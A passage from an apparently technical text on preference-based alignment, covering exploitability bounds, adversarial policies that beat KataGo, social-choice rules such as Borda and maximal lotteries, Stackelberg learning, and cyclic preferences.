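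In the task with three endings, let μ be the coin-tossing policy, so p = 1/4 and log(1/p) is about 1.39. With τ = 0.1 and an exact solution of the regularised game, the upper bound on exploitability is 0.139. The regularised equilibrium policy reaches A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.52, 0.08 and 0.40, and the best response, "always C", beats this policy 53.6% of the time. Its exploitability is therefore about 0.036, roughly a quarter of the bound and half the exploitability of the reference policy. With τ = 0.01, the bound falls to 0.014.

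The bound is much less useful for long outputs. Suppose a language model writes 500-token answers and the reference policy gives every token a probability of at least 10%. The least likely answer could then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, which makes log(1/p) about 1,150. Even with τ = 0.01, the bound is 11.5, although exploitability cannot exceed 0.5.

The earlier inequality still gives a useful bound here if KL(π′‖μ) replaces log(1/p). With τ = 0.01, an opponent whose divergence from the reference policy is 10 can win at most 60% of comparisons, plus ε. The regularised solution is therefore hard to beat for policies fairly close to the reference, but the inequality may not give a useful guarantee against policies whose answers are very different.

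### Exact values and trained opponents

In a small task, a program can compute exploitability exactly. If the judge compares final states, the program first calculates how often π reaches each one and each final state's win rate against π. It then works backwards from these win rates to find the best response. If the judge compares whole trajectories, the program may have to do this for every possible history, which is practical only for short episodes.

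According to Timbers and colleagues, calculating exploitability exactly is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, which makes exact calculation infeasible for both.

The alternative is to freeze π and train an opponent against it. The opponent can't do better than the best response, so its win rate minus 1/2 is a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. The search could query the frozen player's policy to predict its responses.

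The method was tested in games where the exact answer was known. Against a player that acts at random, the neural-network version found 94% of the available gain in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc poker. In a version of no-limit hold'em with only a few bet sizes, it found 99% of the available gain against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls. An older method built specifically for poker found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one that always calls.

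An opponent's failure to win is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' method learned to exploit an early version of a program but not later versions. They suspected that, against the later versions, their opponent never won at the start of training and so had nothing to learn from. The experiment doesn't show whether the later versions were harder to exploit or the search failed.

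Sampling error also affects the measured win rate. With 1,000 comparisons, a rate near one half is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. A researcher who trains many opponents and reports the highest observed win rate will tend to overstate exploitability, because that rate is probably due partly to chance. Testing the chosen opponent on fresh comparisons removes this bias.

Some algorithms use trained opponents both to measure a policy's exploitability and to improve the policy. *ApproxED* (2023) learns best responses in games with continuous actions, then adjusts the players' strategies to reduce the estimated exploitability. The algorithm in *The Power of Exploiter* trains a main player and, alongside it, a second player to find the main player's weaknesses.

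### Fixed panels and logged data

Comparing a policy with a fixed panel of opponents takes less compute. The panel's highest win rate against the policy also gives a lower bound on exploitability, but usually a weaker one, since nobody chose or trained the opponents to beat this policy. For example, "always A" wins 90% of the time against a panel containing only "always B", and adding "always C" to the panel reveals its weakness. Adding mixtures of existing panel members never raises the bound, because a mixture's win rate is an average of theirs. Benchmark win rates for language models are also measured against a fixed panel, often with a single opponent.

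When new comparisons are too expensive or risky, exploitability has to be estimated from old records. Abe and Kaneko do this with games that other policies played. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded games that the new policies would have been more likely to produce than the old ones were. If the records compare pairs of trajectories from the coin-tossing policy, only one comparison in 16 has B on the left and C on the right, so each of these gets a weight of 16 in an estimate of how "always B" would do against "always C". If the old policy had never chosen "go", the records could not provide an estimate.

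The weights grow quickly with the length of the episode. Suppose an old policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and two new deterministic policies would each make one particular sequence of choices. A pair of trajectories matching those two sequences would have a weight of 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, but would almost certainly not be in the records.

Abe and Kaneko reduce this problem with doubly robust estimators. A learned model predicts how well a policy will do, and the weighted records correct the model's errors. One of their estimators also replaces the product of ratios over all steps with a single ratio comparing how often the old and new policies reach a given state and take given actions there. They prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded games, provided the old policies had some chance of taking every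 action the new ones might take.

Their method searches for the best response only within a chosen class of policies, so it can miss a stronger opponent outside that class. But taking the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to push the result up, so an estimate from logged data is not a guaranteed lower bound, unlike the true win rate of a trained opponent.

### Trained opponents against Go programs

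A very strong player can still be highly exploitable, and the clearest demonstration is in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, the number of search steps before each move.

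The researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves. During its search it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

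The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar scoring weakness in their own Go program.

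They repeated the attack against the patched program. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The table gives the new adversary's results.

| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
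| None, patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits, unpatched | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits, unpatched | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits, unpatched | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. If the players take each colour equally often, Go has a value of 1/2, like the preference game. A 97.3% loss rate would then put KataGo's exploitability at about 0.47 or higher, out of a maximum of 0.5.

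KataGo beats human professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but human amateurs beat the adversary. Earlier research had suggested that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players improve, which would have made high exploitability less likely in a program as strong as KataGo.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

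In normal play, one of the world's best players needed a head start to compete with KataGo, while an expert who knew the ring strategy could give KataGo a head start and still win. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 described a July 2026 match between KataGo and the leading South Korean player, Shin Jinseo, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by four and a half points, with a two-stone head start worth about 17 points. 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that he also won the third game.

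### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won few games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained it further against the new version, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later KataGo networks that had more training on ring positions. They also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary. Finally, they tested whether the weakness came from the design of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small patches. To do this, they replaced it with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

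All three defended programs lost to newly trained adversaries. The win rates below come from several adversaries.

| Defended program | Visits | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
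| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of the rules against repeating a position. The other adversaries in the table used variations on the ring attack that human players would easily handle.

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already played. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack is easy, but defending against an opponent that can adapt is much harder.

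The adversaries from earlier rounds are a panel rather than a best response, and KataGo's results against them greatly understated its exploitability. Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the vulnerability. A program that plays only itself may rarely see the positions that an unusual opponent would create.

Exploitability alone also doesn't measure how hard a program's weaknesses are to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both have the maximum exploitability, although the first is obviously the better player. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find a winning opponent. Nobody expects a program to play a game as complex as Go perfectly, so the surprising part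 of the Go results is how little training it took to find the weaknesses.

In Go, the adversary wins by steering KataGo into positions that it misjudges. In the preference game, each policy produces its trajectory alone, so an opponent can't lead it into unfamiliar states and can only win by producing a trajectory that the judge prefers. Because the judge is uncertain, a flaw in a policy also doesn't automatically raise exploitability to its maximum. For example, the reply that beats "Always A" wins only 60% of the time. As in Go, though, strong results against familiar opponents, including copies of the policy itself, can't establish that exploitability is low.

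## The equilibrium policy and other notions of a best policy

Measuring policies by exploitability assumes that the best policy is one that no other policy can beat. Voting theory has other ways to pick a winner from pairwise comparisons, and they often give different winners. To compare them, we can treat each policy that doesn't randomise as a candidate. In the task with three endings, the candidates are "always A", "always B" and "always C". For a language model with a fixed prompt, they are the model's possible answers. One candidate beats another if it wins more than half of their comparisons.

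### Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners

A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other. The task with three endings has none, because every ending loses to another. If the judge preferred A to C 60% of the time instead of 40%, A would be the Condorcet winner.

Always choosing a Condorcet winner is also the only equilibrium policy. Against a policy that sometimes chooses something else, it ties when both choose the same candidate and wins more than half the time otherwise. Conversely, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if preferences have no ties, an equilibrium policy that doesn't randomise must always choose a Condorcet winner. Cycles among the other candidates make no difference. In one of their examples, an answer beats three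 others in 53%, 52% and 51% of comparisons, and the equilibrium policy always gives that answer even though the other three form a cycle.

A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other candidates. At least one always exists, but ties are common. In the task with three endings, each candidate beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners.

A Borda winner has the highest win rate against a candidate drawn uniformly at random. These win rates are 60% for A, 46.7% for C and 43.3% for B, so A is the Borda winner. Unlike the Copeland rule, the Borda rule accounts for the size of each win.

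The Copeland and Borda rules can both select a candidate that the equilibrium policy never chooses. Dudík and colleagues give an example with five candidates. The fourth beats the second and third in 60% of comparisons and the fifth in 75%, which makes it both the Copeland winner and the Borda winner, but it loses to the first in 75%. The equilibrium policy chooses each of the first three candidates with probability 1/3.

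| | Always exists? | Unique? | Randomises? | Choice in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | No | Yes, if it exists | No | None |
| Copeland winner | Yes | Often tied | No | A, B and C tie |
| Borda winner | Yes | Usually | No | A |
| Equilibrium policy | Yes | Usually | If every candidate loses to another | A 2/7, B 1/7, C 4/7 |

The names vary between papers. Swamy and colleagues define the Copeland winer by its total margin over the other candidates, which is the Borda rule in the table. The two rules agree when every comparison between different candidates has a certain result.

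### What a fitted reward selects

A Bradley-Terry reward fitted on evenly sampled pairs ranks candidates in the same order as the Borda rule, a known result that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also notes. The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. Setting the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each score to zero gives, for every candidate i,

Σ P(i ≻ j) = Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)), with both sums over all candidates j.

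Each candidate's total number of wins under the fitted model must therefore equal its total in the data. If i has a higher score than k, every term on the right is larger for i than for k, so i must have won more comparisons. This is why the fit in the task with three endings puts A first, C second and B last.

The same argument works when the pairs are not evenly sampled. If both trajectories in each pair come from a policy π, the sums become averages weighted by π, and the scores rank the candidates by their win rates against π. Maximising this reward without a KL penalty therefore gives a best response to the policy that generated the data. In the task, the best response to the coin-tossing policy is "always A", which has an exploitability of 0.1, compared with 0.075 for the coin-tossing policy. If the data came from the equilibrium policy, every ending would win half its comparisons,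 so all the scores would be equal.

Maximizing a fitted reward can also fail to select a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues describe five labellers, two of whom rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, while the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 3 is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But answer 1 beats answer 2 unanimously, so its average win rate against the other answers is 70%, compared with 60% for answer 3. Maximizing the fitted reward selects answer 1, while the equilibrium policy selects answer 3.

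The equilibrium policy doesn't obviously make the better choice here. Two of the five labellers rank answer 3 last and none ranks answer 1 last, so someone looking for a compromise might choose answer 1. Someone who thinks the majority should prevail would choose answer 3.

### Copies and irrelevant candidates

The Borda rule's result can change when candidates are added to the list, even if they are identical to one already there. The table shows each candidate's average win rate before and after two more copies of C are added to a list of A, B and C.

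| | One C | Three copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52% |
| B | 43.3% | 54% |
| Each copy of C | 46.7% | 48% |

The Borda winner changes from A to B, which is the most exploitable ending. B also becomes the only Copeland winner, because it beats three candidates and each of the others beats only one.

The equilibrium policy still ends in A with probability 2/7, in B with probability 1/7 and in some copy of C with probability 4/7, because the copies give an opponent no new replies. The policy is no longer unique, since it can divide the 4/7 among the copies in any way, but the three probabilities are still unique.

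Copies are common in practice. Dudík and colleagues point out that a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically, and a language model can give the same answer in many wordings. Having three copies of C affects a fitted reward in the same way as sampling C three times as often as A or B.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, near-copies can change the equilibrium no matter how close they are to the original. But if each of a near-copy's win probabilities is within ε of an exact copy's, no opponent's win rate against the old equilibrium policy can change by more than ε. That policy's exploitability is therefore at most ε.

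A candidate that loses to every other candidate can also change the Borda winner. If we add a fourth ending, D, that loses to A 55% of the time, to B 60% of the time and to C every time, the average win rate becomes 60% for C and 58.75% for A, so C replaces A as the Borda winner. The equilibrium policy doesn't change and never chooses D.

The Smith set is the smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, an equilibrium policy never chooses an answer outside the Smith set. It may not use every answer in the set, and they give a cycle of four answers in which the equilibrium policy uses only three.

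### Small changes in a population

Munos and colleagues use an example with three possible answers, X, Y and Z, and a population of three groups to show how sensitive a reward maximiser can be. The first group always prefers Y to X, the second X to Z, and the third Z to Y. Each group is indifferent in the other two comparisons.

With groups of equal size, each answer beats one other two-thirds of the time, and the equilibrium policy gives each answer with probability 1/3. If the first group's share is instead 1/3 − ε and the other two groups have 1/3 + ε/2 each, the equilibrium policy gives X and Y with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and Z with probability 1/3 − ε. A reward maximiser chooses X if ε is positive and Y if ε is negative. The table shows the results for ε = 0.01 and ε = −0.01.

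| | First group slightly smaller | First group slightly larger |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the three groups | 32.3%, 33.8%, 33.8% | 34.3%, 32.8%, 32.8% |
| Reward-maximising choice | Always X | Always Y |
| Equilibrium probabilities of X, Y and Z | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% |

Changing the size of one group by two percentage points completely changes the reward maximiser's answer. Each answer is also easy to beat. For instance, when the first group is slightly smaller, Y beats "always X" about 66% of the time.

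Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is less sensitive to the make-up of the population. That is true in this example, but a small change in preferences can change an equilibrium policy abruptly. In the task with three endings, suppose C's win rate against A falls from 60% towards 50%. The equilibrium policy approaches one that ends in A a third of the time and in C two-thirds of the time. Once A has even a slight lead over C, A is a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy always chooses it.

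The jump does little harm because exploitability changes gradually. If A beats C 51% of the time, the policy that mixes A and C in these proportions loses to its best response, "always A", only 50.7% of the time. A learner with slightly wrong estimates of the preferences may therefore find a policy that is very different from the true equilibrium but almost as hard to beat.

### The axioms behind maximal lotteries

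Social choice theorists call the equilibrium policy a maximal lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that choosing a maximal lottery is the only rule that satisfies two conditions, given some technical requirements such as continuity.

The first condition, population consistency, requires that if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined population chooses it too. The equilibrium policy satisfies this because its win rate in the combined population is an average of its win rates in the two groups. If both are at least one half against every opponent, the average is too. Swamy and colleagues consider this condition especially important for reusing preference data, since merging two datasets that yield the same policy can't change the result.

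The second condition, composition consistency, concerns groups of similar candidates, where no voter ranks an outsider between two members of the group. The group's total probability must not depend on how many members it has, and the rule must divide that total among the members as it would if they were the only candidates. Suppose C comes in two versions that do equally well against A and equally well against B, and the judge prefers the first version to the second 60% of the time. C's entire probability of 4/7 then goes to the first version, and the probabilities of A and B stay the same.

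The Borda rule satisfies population consistency, because an option's score in a merged population is a weighted average of its scores in the separate populations. It fails composition consistency, as the example with three copies of C shows. No rule without randomisation satisfies both conditions.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also cites a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt. Kenneth Arrow had shown that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Brandl and Brandt showed that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies them. But their result assumes that, when comparing two lotteries, voters prefer the one more likely to produce the better option. Someone who cares how much better one option is than another need not accept that assumption.

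### Objections to the equilibrium policy

The equilibrium policy may have to randomise, which Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider undesirable where users need consistent and reliable answers. The policy randomises only when every candidate loses to another, so a policy that always made the same choice would lose most comparisons with some alternative. How serious this is depends on the margins. In the task with three endings, "always A" has an exploitability of 0.1, which may be acceptable in return for predictable behaviour.

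Liu and colleagues see randomisation as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences, whereas a fully optimised reward leads to a single answer. In a simulation in *Jackpot!* with colours as the options, a reward-trained policy settles on one arbitrary colour. But the equilibrium policy randomises because of cycles in the preferences, and its probabilities may have little to do with how many people hold each view. Pásztor and colleagues analyse a population of three types, who rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Suppose their shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. By their formula, the equilibrium policy chooses A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, so it chooses C four times as often as B even though fewer people rank C first.

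An option's equilibrium probability can fall when the judge prefers it more strongly. In the task with three endings, suppose the judge prefers A to B every time, instead of 90% of the time. The equilibrium probability of A falls from 2/7, about 29%, to 25%. C's probability rises to 62.5%, because otherwise "always A" would beat the policy. The probabilities make the policy hard to beat, and they don't measure support for each option.

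If there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer the first, the equilibrium policy always gives the first. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a different payoff could make the policy reproduce the 51–49 split. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this means giving each answer with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward. They prove that no smooth payoff will do this in general if it depends only on the ratio of two answers' target probabilities and takes the same form for any number of answers. It is possible if the payoff can depend on the number of answers, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

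Maximising a regularised reward can produce answers in proportion to opinion, which the game can't. If the reference policy gives every answer equal probability and the KL penalty has weight 1, the best policy is exactly proportional to exp(r). When there are two answers, a policy that matches opinion also has low exploitability. If a share q of people prefers the first answer, where q is at least one half, the matching policy has an exploitability of (1 − q)(q − 1/2). This is 0.005 for a 51–49 split and never exceeds 0.0625. Someone who wants proportional answers can therefore get them from a policy that is still hard to beat, but has to make proportionality an explicit goal.

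There is also a gap between the ideal game and the versions that developers train. Shi and colleagues replace the payoff P(x ≻ y) with Ψ(P(x ≻ y)), where Ψ is a function that can represent either a deliberate change or the errors of a learned preference model. Assuming no ties, they prove that the game selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

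The learned model therefore only has to predict the winner of each pair correctly. To keep the policy inside the Smith set, a function Ψ that is continuous at 1/2 must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), so that swapping the two answers only swaps the payoffs. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee this symmetry. Averaging a model's estimates over both orders of the pair restores it.

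Even a game that meets both criteria can have a poor solution. If the payoff depends only on which answer has the majority, the policy stays inside the Smith set, but in the task with three endings it gives each ending a probability of one third, which is no harder to beat than "always A". With a KL penalty, the equilibrium gives some probability to every answer the reference policy can produce, including answers outside the Smith set.

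### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomisation by having the players move in turn. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other, the follower, responds. Here the leader gives an answer y, and the follower sees it and tries to produce an answer y′ that the judge prefers. Without penalties, the leader's problem is

max over y of min over y′ of P(y ≻ y′).

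The solution is the candidate with the lowest exploitability, which is A in the task with three endings. The follower responds to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A.

The leader gives up the equilibrium policy's guaranteed win rate of one half in exchange for a predictable answer. Randomising doesn't help the leader, because the follower sees the answer itself. If the follower saw only the leader's probabilities, von Neumann's theorem would apply and the equilibrium policy would again guarantee one half.

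The follower is also useful after training. Suppose that users are split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and that a user can keep asking for another answer. Independent draws from the equilibrium policy include the user's favourite with probability 56% after two answers and 70% after three. If the follower instead chooses each new answer in response to the previous one, these figures rise to 67% and 100%, because it moves around the cycle without repeating itself. Drawing from the equilibrium policy and discarding any answer already shown would do equally well in this example.

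Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as both leader and follower. They learned the preference function from 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. The table shows how often each role's answers won against those of other models under the preference model.

| Opponent | Leader's win rate | Follower's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| Trained with a reward model | 61.3% | 65.6% |
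| Trained towards the Nash equilibrium | 50.3% | 59.4% |

The leader and the Nash-trained model are evenly matched, so the follower's advantage comes from the second attempt. The comparison is unequal because the follower saw an earlier answer, while the other models answered only once. But the other models gained less when they also had a second attempt. When the Nash-trained model revised its own answers, the preference model favoured the revision only 49.3% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the Stackelberg-trained model.

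The results were more mixed with an eight-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as the judge, the starting model had a length-corrected win rate of 8.8%, compared with 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On a test of following precise instructions, the starting model scored 67.5%, the leader 71.7% and the follower 61.9%. Neither experiment tests whether the leader handles cycles better than an equilibrium policy does.

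### How often preferences form cycles

If cycles were rare, the equilibrium policy would usually choose the Condorcet winner. It would still have an advantage over a fitted reward in cases like the five labellers example, but the arguments about randomisation would matter much less.

The best-known evidence on individuals comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose slightly and the prize fell by 25 cents. People tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart, which creates a cycle. From a group of 18 students, Tversky selected eight who had shown signs of this pattern in a first session, and each then made every comparison 20 times. He concluded that most of the eight had cyclic preferences.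 In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a corrected statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of them.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) raised a more basic problem in *Transitivity of Preferences*. A person's ranking may change from moment to moment, so their majority choices can form a cycle even though they are consistent each time they choose. This explanation fails if the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A sum to more than 2, because any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of those preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the datasets were compatible with a mixture of consistent rankings. However, in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2022), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani used response times as well as choices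 to separate preferences from noise, and found that some of the cycles were genuine.

In the task with three endings, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to 2.2, so at least a fifth of the judges would need to have cyclic preferences themselves. But the preference game depends only on the probabilities, so the equilibrium policy is the same whether a cycle comes from inconsistent people, changing moods or disagreement between people.

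Kenneth May found cycles in both group and individual preferences in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). He asked 62 students to choose between each pair of three hypothetical marriage partners, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The first beat the second by 39 to 23, the second beat the third by 57 to 5, and the third beat the first by 33 to 29. Seventeen of the students, about 27%, had cyclic preferences individually.

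For larger populations, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three options and found a majority cycle in about 6% of them. They also prove that, with at least three labellers, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers each labeller ranks grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero, and with three labellers it falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers.

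These theorems are weaker evidence about real preferences than they may seem. In Liu and colleagues' model, each labeller builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining answers, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. The chance that a labeller ranks answer i above answer j is then the weight of i divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry model, so the preferences of the whole population of labellers have no cycles. Cycles appear because a small sample of labellers gives a noisy estimate of those preferences. For any fixed set of answers with unequal weights, the cycles would disappear with enough labellers. The theorems do apply if the aim is to satisfy those particular labellers, or if a developer treats a few votes on each pair as the true preference.

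Dudík and colleagues used simulated user clicks to compare 136 ways of ranking search results. The more methods they compared, the less often one of them beat all the others. But the cycles were small, and across more than a million sets of methods, the equilibrium policy usually used one or three methods and never more than five. In over 99.9% of cases, it included at least one Copeland winner.

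Xu and colleagues found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that language models also produce cyclic preferences when they act as judges. As a result, the ranking of a group of language models can depend on which model they are all compared against.

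## Why winning comparisons differs from earning a high return

Suppose a reward exists and the judge usually prefers the trajectory with the higher return. Ordinary reinforcement learning would look for the policy with the highest expected return. Wang and colleagues state that this is also the equilibrium policy, provided the transitions are deterministic.

With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, a policy can produce any feasible trajectory with certainty. The trajectory with the highest return is then a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy and the policy with the highest expected return both always produce it. If several trajectories tie for the highest return, any mixture of them is an equilibrium and maximizes expected return.

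In a random environment, choosing a policy means choosing a probability distribution over trajectories. The goals of winning comparisons and earning a high return still agree if one policy is at least as likely as any other to exceed any given return, a property called stochastic dominance. An opponent could then do no better than copy that policy and win half the time, counting a tie as half a win. But often no such policy exists, because the actions that make a very good result more likely also make a very bad one more likely.

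### A safe policy and a risky one

Policy X always earns a return of 1. Policy Y earns 4 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the higher return always wins, Y wins 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Y's win rate is

0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−11) ≈ 0.57.

If X and Y are the only options, the equilibrium policy always chooses Y. But Y's expected return is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, much worse than X's. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which the action with the lower average reward wins by 80 percentage points.

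A comparison records which side won but not by how much. If Y's bad result were −1 instead of −10, its expected return would be 2 and it would be the better policy. But if the judge always picks the higher return, this change would not affect any comparison. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can be impossible to identify with such a judge.

A Bradley-Terry judge's choices give more information, because the size of the gap between two returns affects how often the judge picks the lower one. With enough comparisons of individual trajectories, the usual reward-based method would fit a reward that recovers the gaps between −10, 1 and 4. Maximising that reward would select X, the policy with the higher return, which the preference game fails to find. But large gaps take a lot of data to measure, since a return of −10 beats a return of 1 only about once in 60,000 comparisons.

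The judge's reliability also matters. Let the judge prefer x to y with probability σ(β × (r(x) − r(y))), where a larger β means a more reliable judge. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line:

σ(βd) ≈ 1/2 + βd/4.

When β is small, a policy's win rate is close to 1/2 plus β/4 times its lead in expected return. With β = 0.1, X beats Y about 56% of the time, but once β exceeds about 0.53, Y wins more often. A more reliable judge can therefore lead to an equilibrium policy with a lower expected return.

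Random transitions aren't the only cause of disagreement. Munos and colleagues point out that maximising a reward and maximising the probability of winning can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. A KL penalty can produce a disagreement of this kind, because it makes the best policy a mixture of answers. Suppose that the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and that the better answer leads by g points of reward. Maximising the regularised reward gives the better answer odds of exp(g/τ). In the regularised game, its odds are

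exp((σ(g) − 1/2)/τ),

because its win rate always exceeds the other answer's by σ(g) − 1/2. The table shows the probability of the better answer when τ = 0.5.

| Lead in reward | Regularised reward | Regularised game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 61% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 73% |

No lead, however large, can raise the probability in the last column above about 73% unless τ is smaller.

### A cycle of policies from a single reward

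Disagreement between people can produce cycles, but so can chance alone. Consider three policies, each of which draws its return evenly from three values:

- U draws from 2, 4 and 9.
- V draws from 1, 6 and 8.
- W draws from 3, 5 and 7.

All three have an expected return of 5. The table shows which policy has the higher return for each pair of draws from U and V.

| | V draws 1 | V draws 6 | V draws 8 |
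|---|---|---|---|
| **U draws 2** | U | V | V |
| **U draws 4** | U | V | V |
| **U draws 9** | U | U | U |

U beats V five times out of nine. V also beats W five times out of nine, because 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats all three of W's values. W beats U equally often, because 3 beats 2, and 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4. The policies therefore form a cycle, even though the trajectories have a consistent order from 9 down to 1.

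If the higher return always wins, the equilibrium policy chooses each of the three with probability 1/3. Adding 0.5 to each of W's returns would give W the highest expected return, 5.5, without changing the result of any comparison. The equilibrium policy would still choose W with probability only 1/3 and earn about 5.17 on average.

If only the noise in the judge's answers changes, so that they follow the Bradley-Terry model with the original returns, the cycle remains but the margins are smaller and unequal. U beats V 50.3% of the time, while V beats W and W beats U 53% of the time. The equilibrium policy now chooses U and V about 48% of the time each and W only 4%.

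### Preferences between lotteries

In the standard theory of choice between lotteries, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a person assigns a utility u(x) to each outcome x and prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, so their preferences can't form a cycle. But people sometimes choose in ways that the theory can't represent. For example, someone might value a 90% chance of winning 30 at 25 and a 30% chance of winning 100 at 27, but prefer the first gamble when offered a choice between them.

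In the 1980s Peter Fishburn developed a more general theory, known as skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It replaces u(x) with a function φ(x, y), which measures how strongly a person prefers x to y. Skew-symmetric means that φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). Bilinear means that the function extends to lotteries p and q by averaging:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y), summed over all pairs x, y.

The person prefers p to q if the result is positive.

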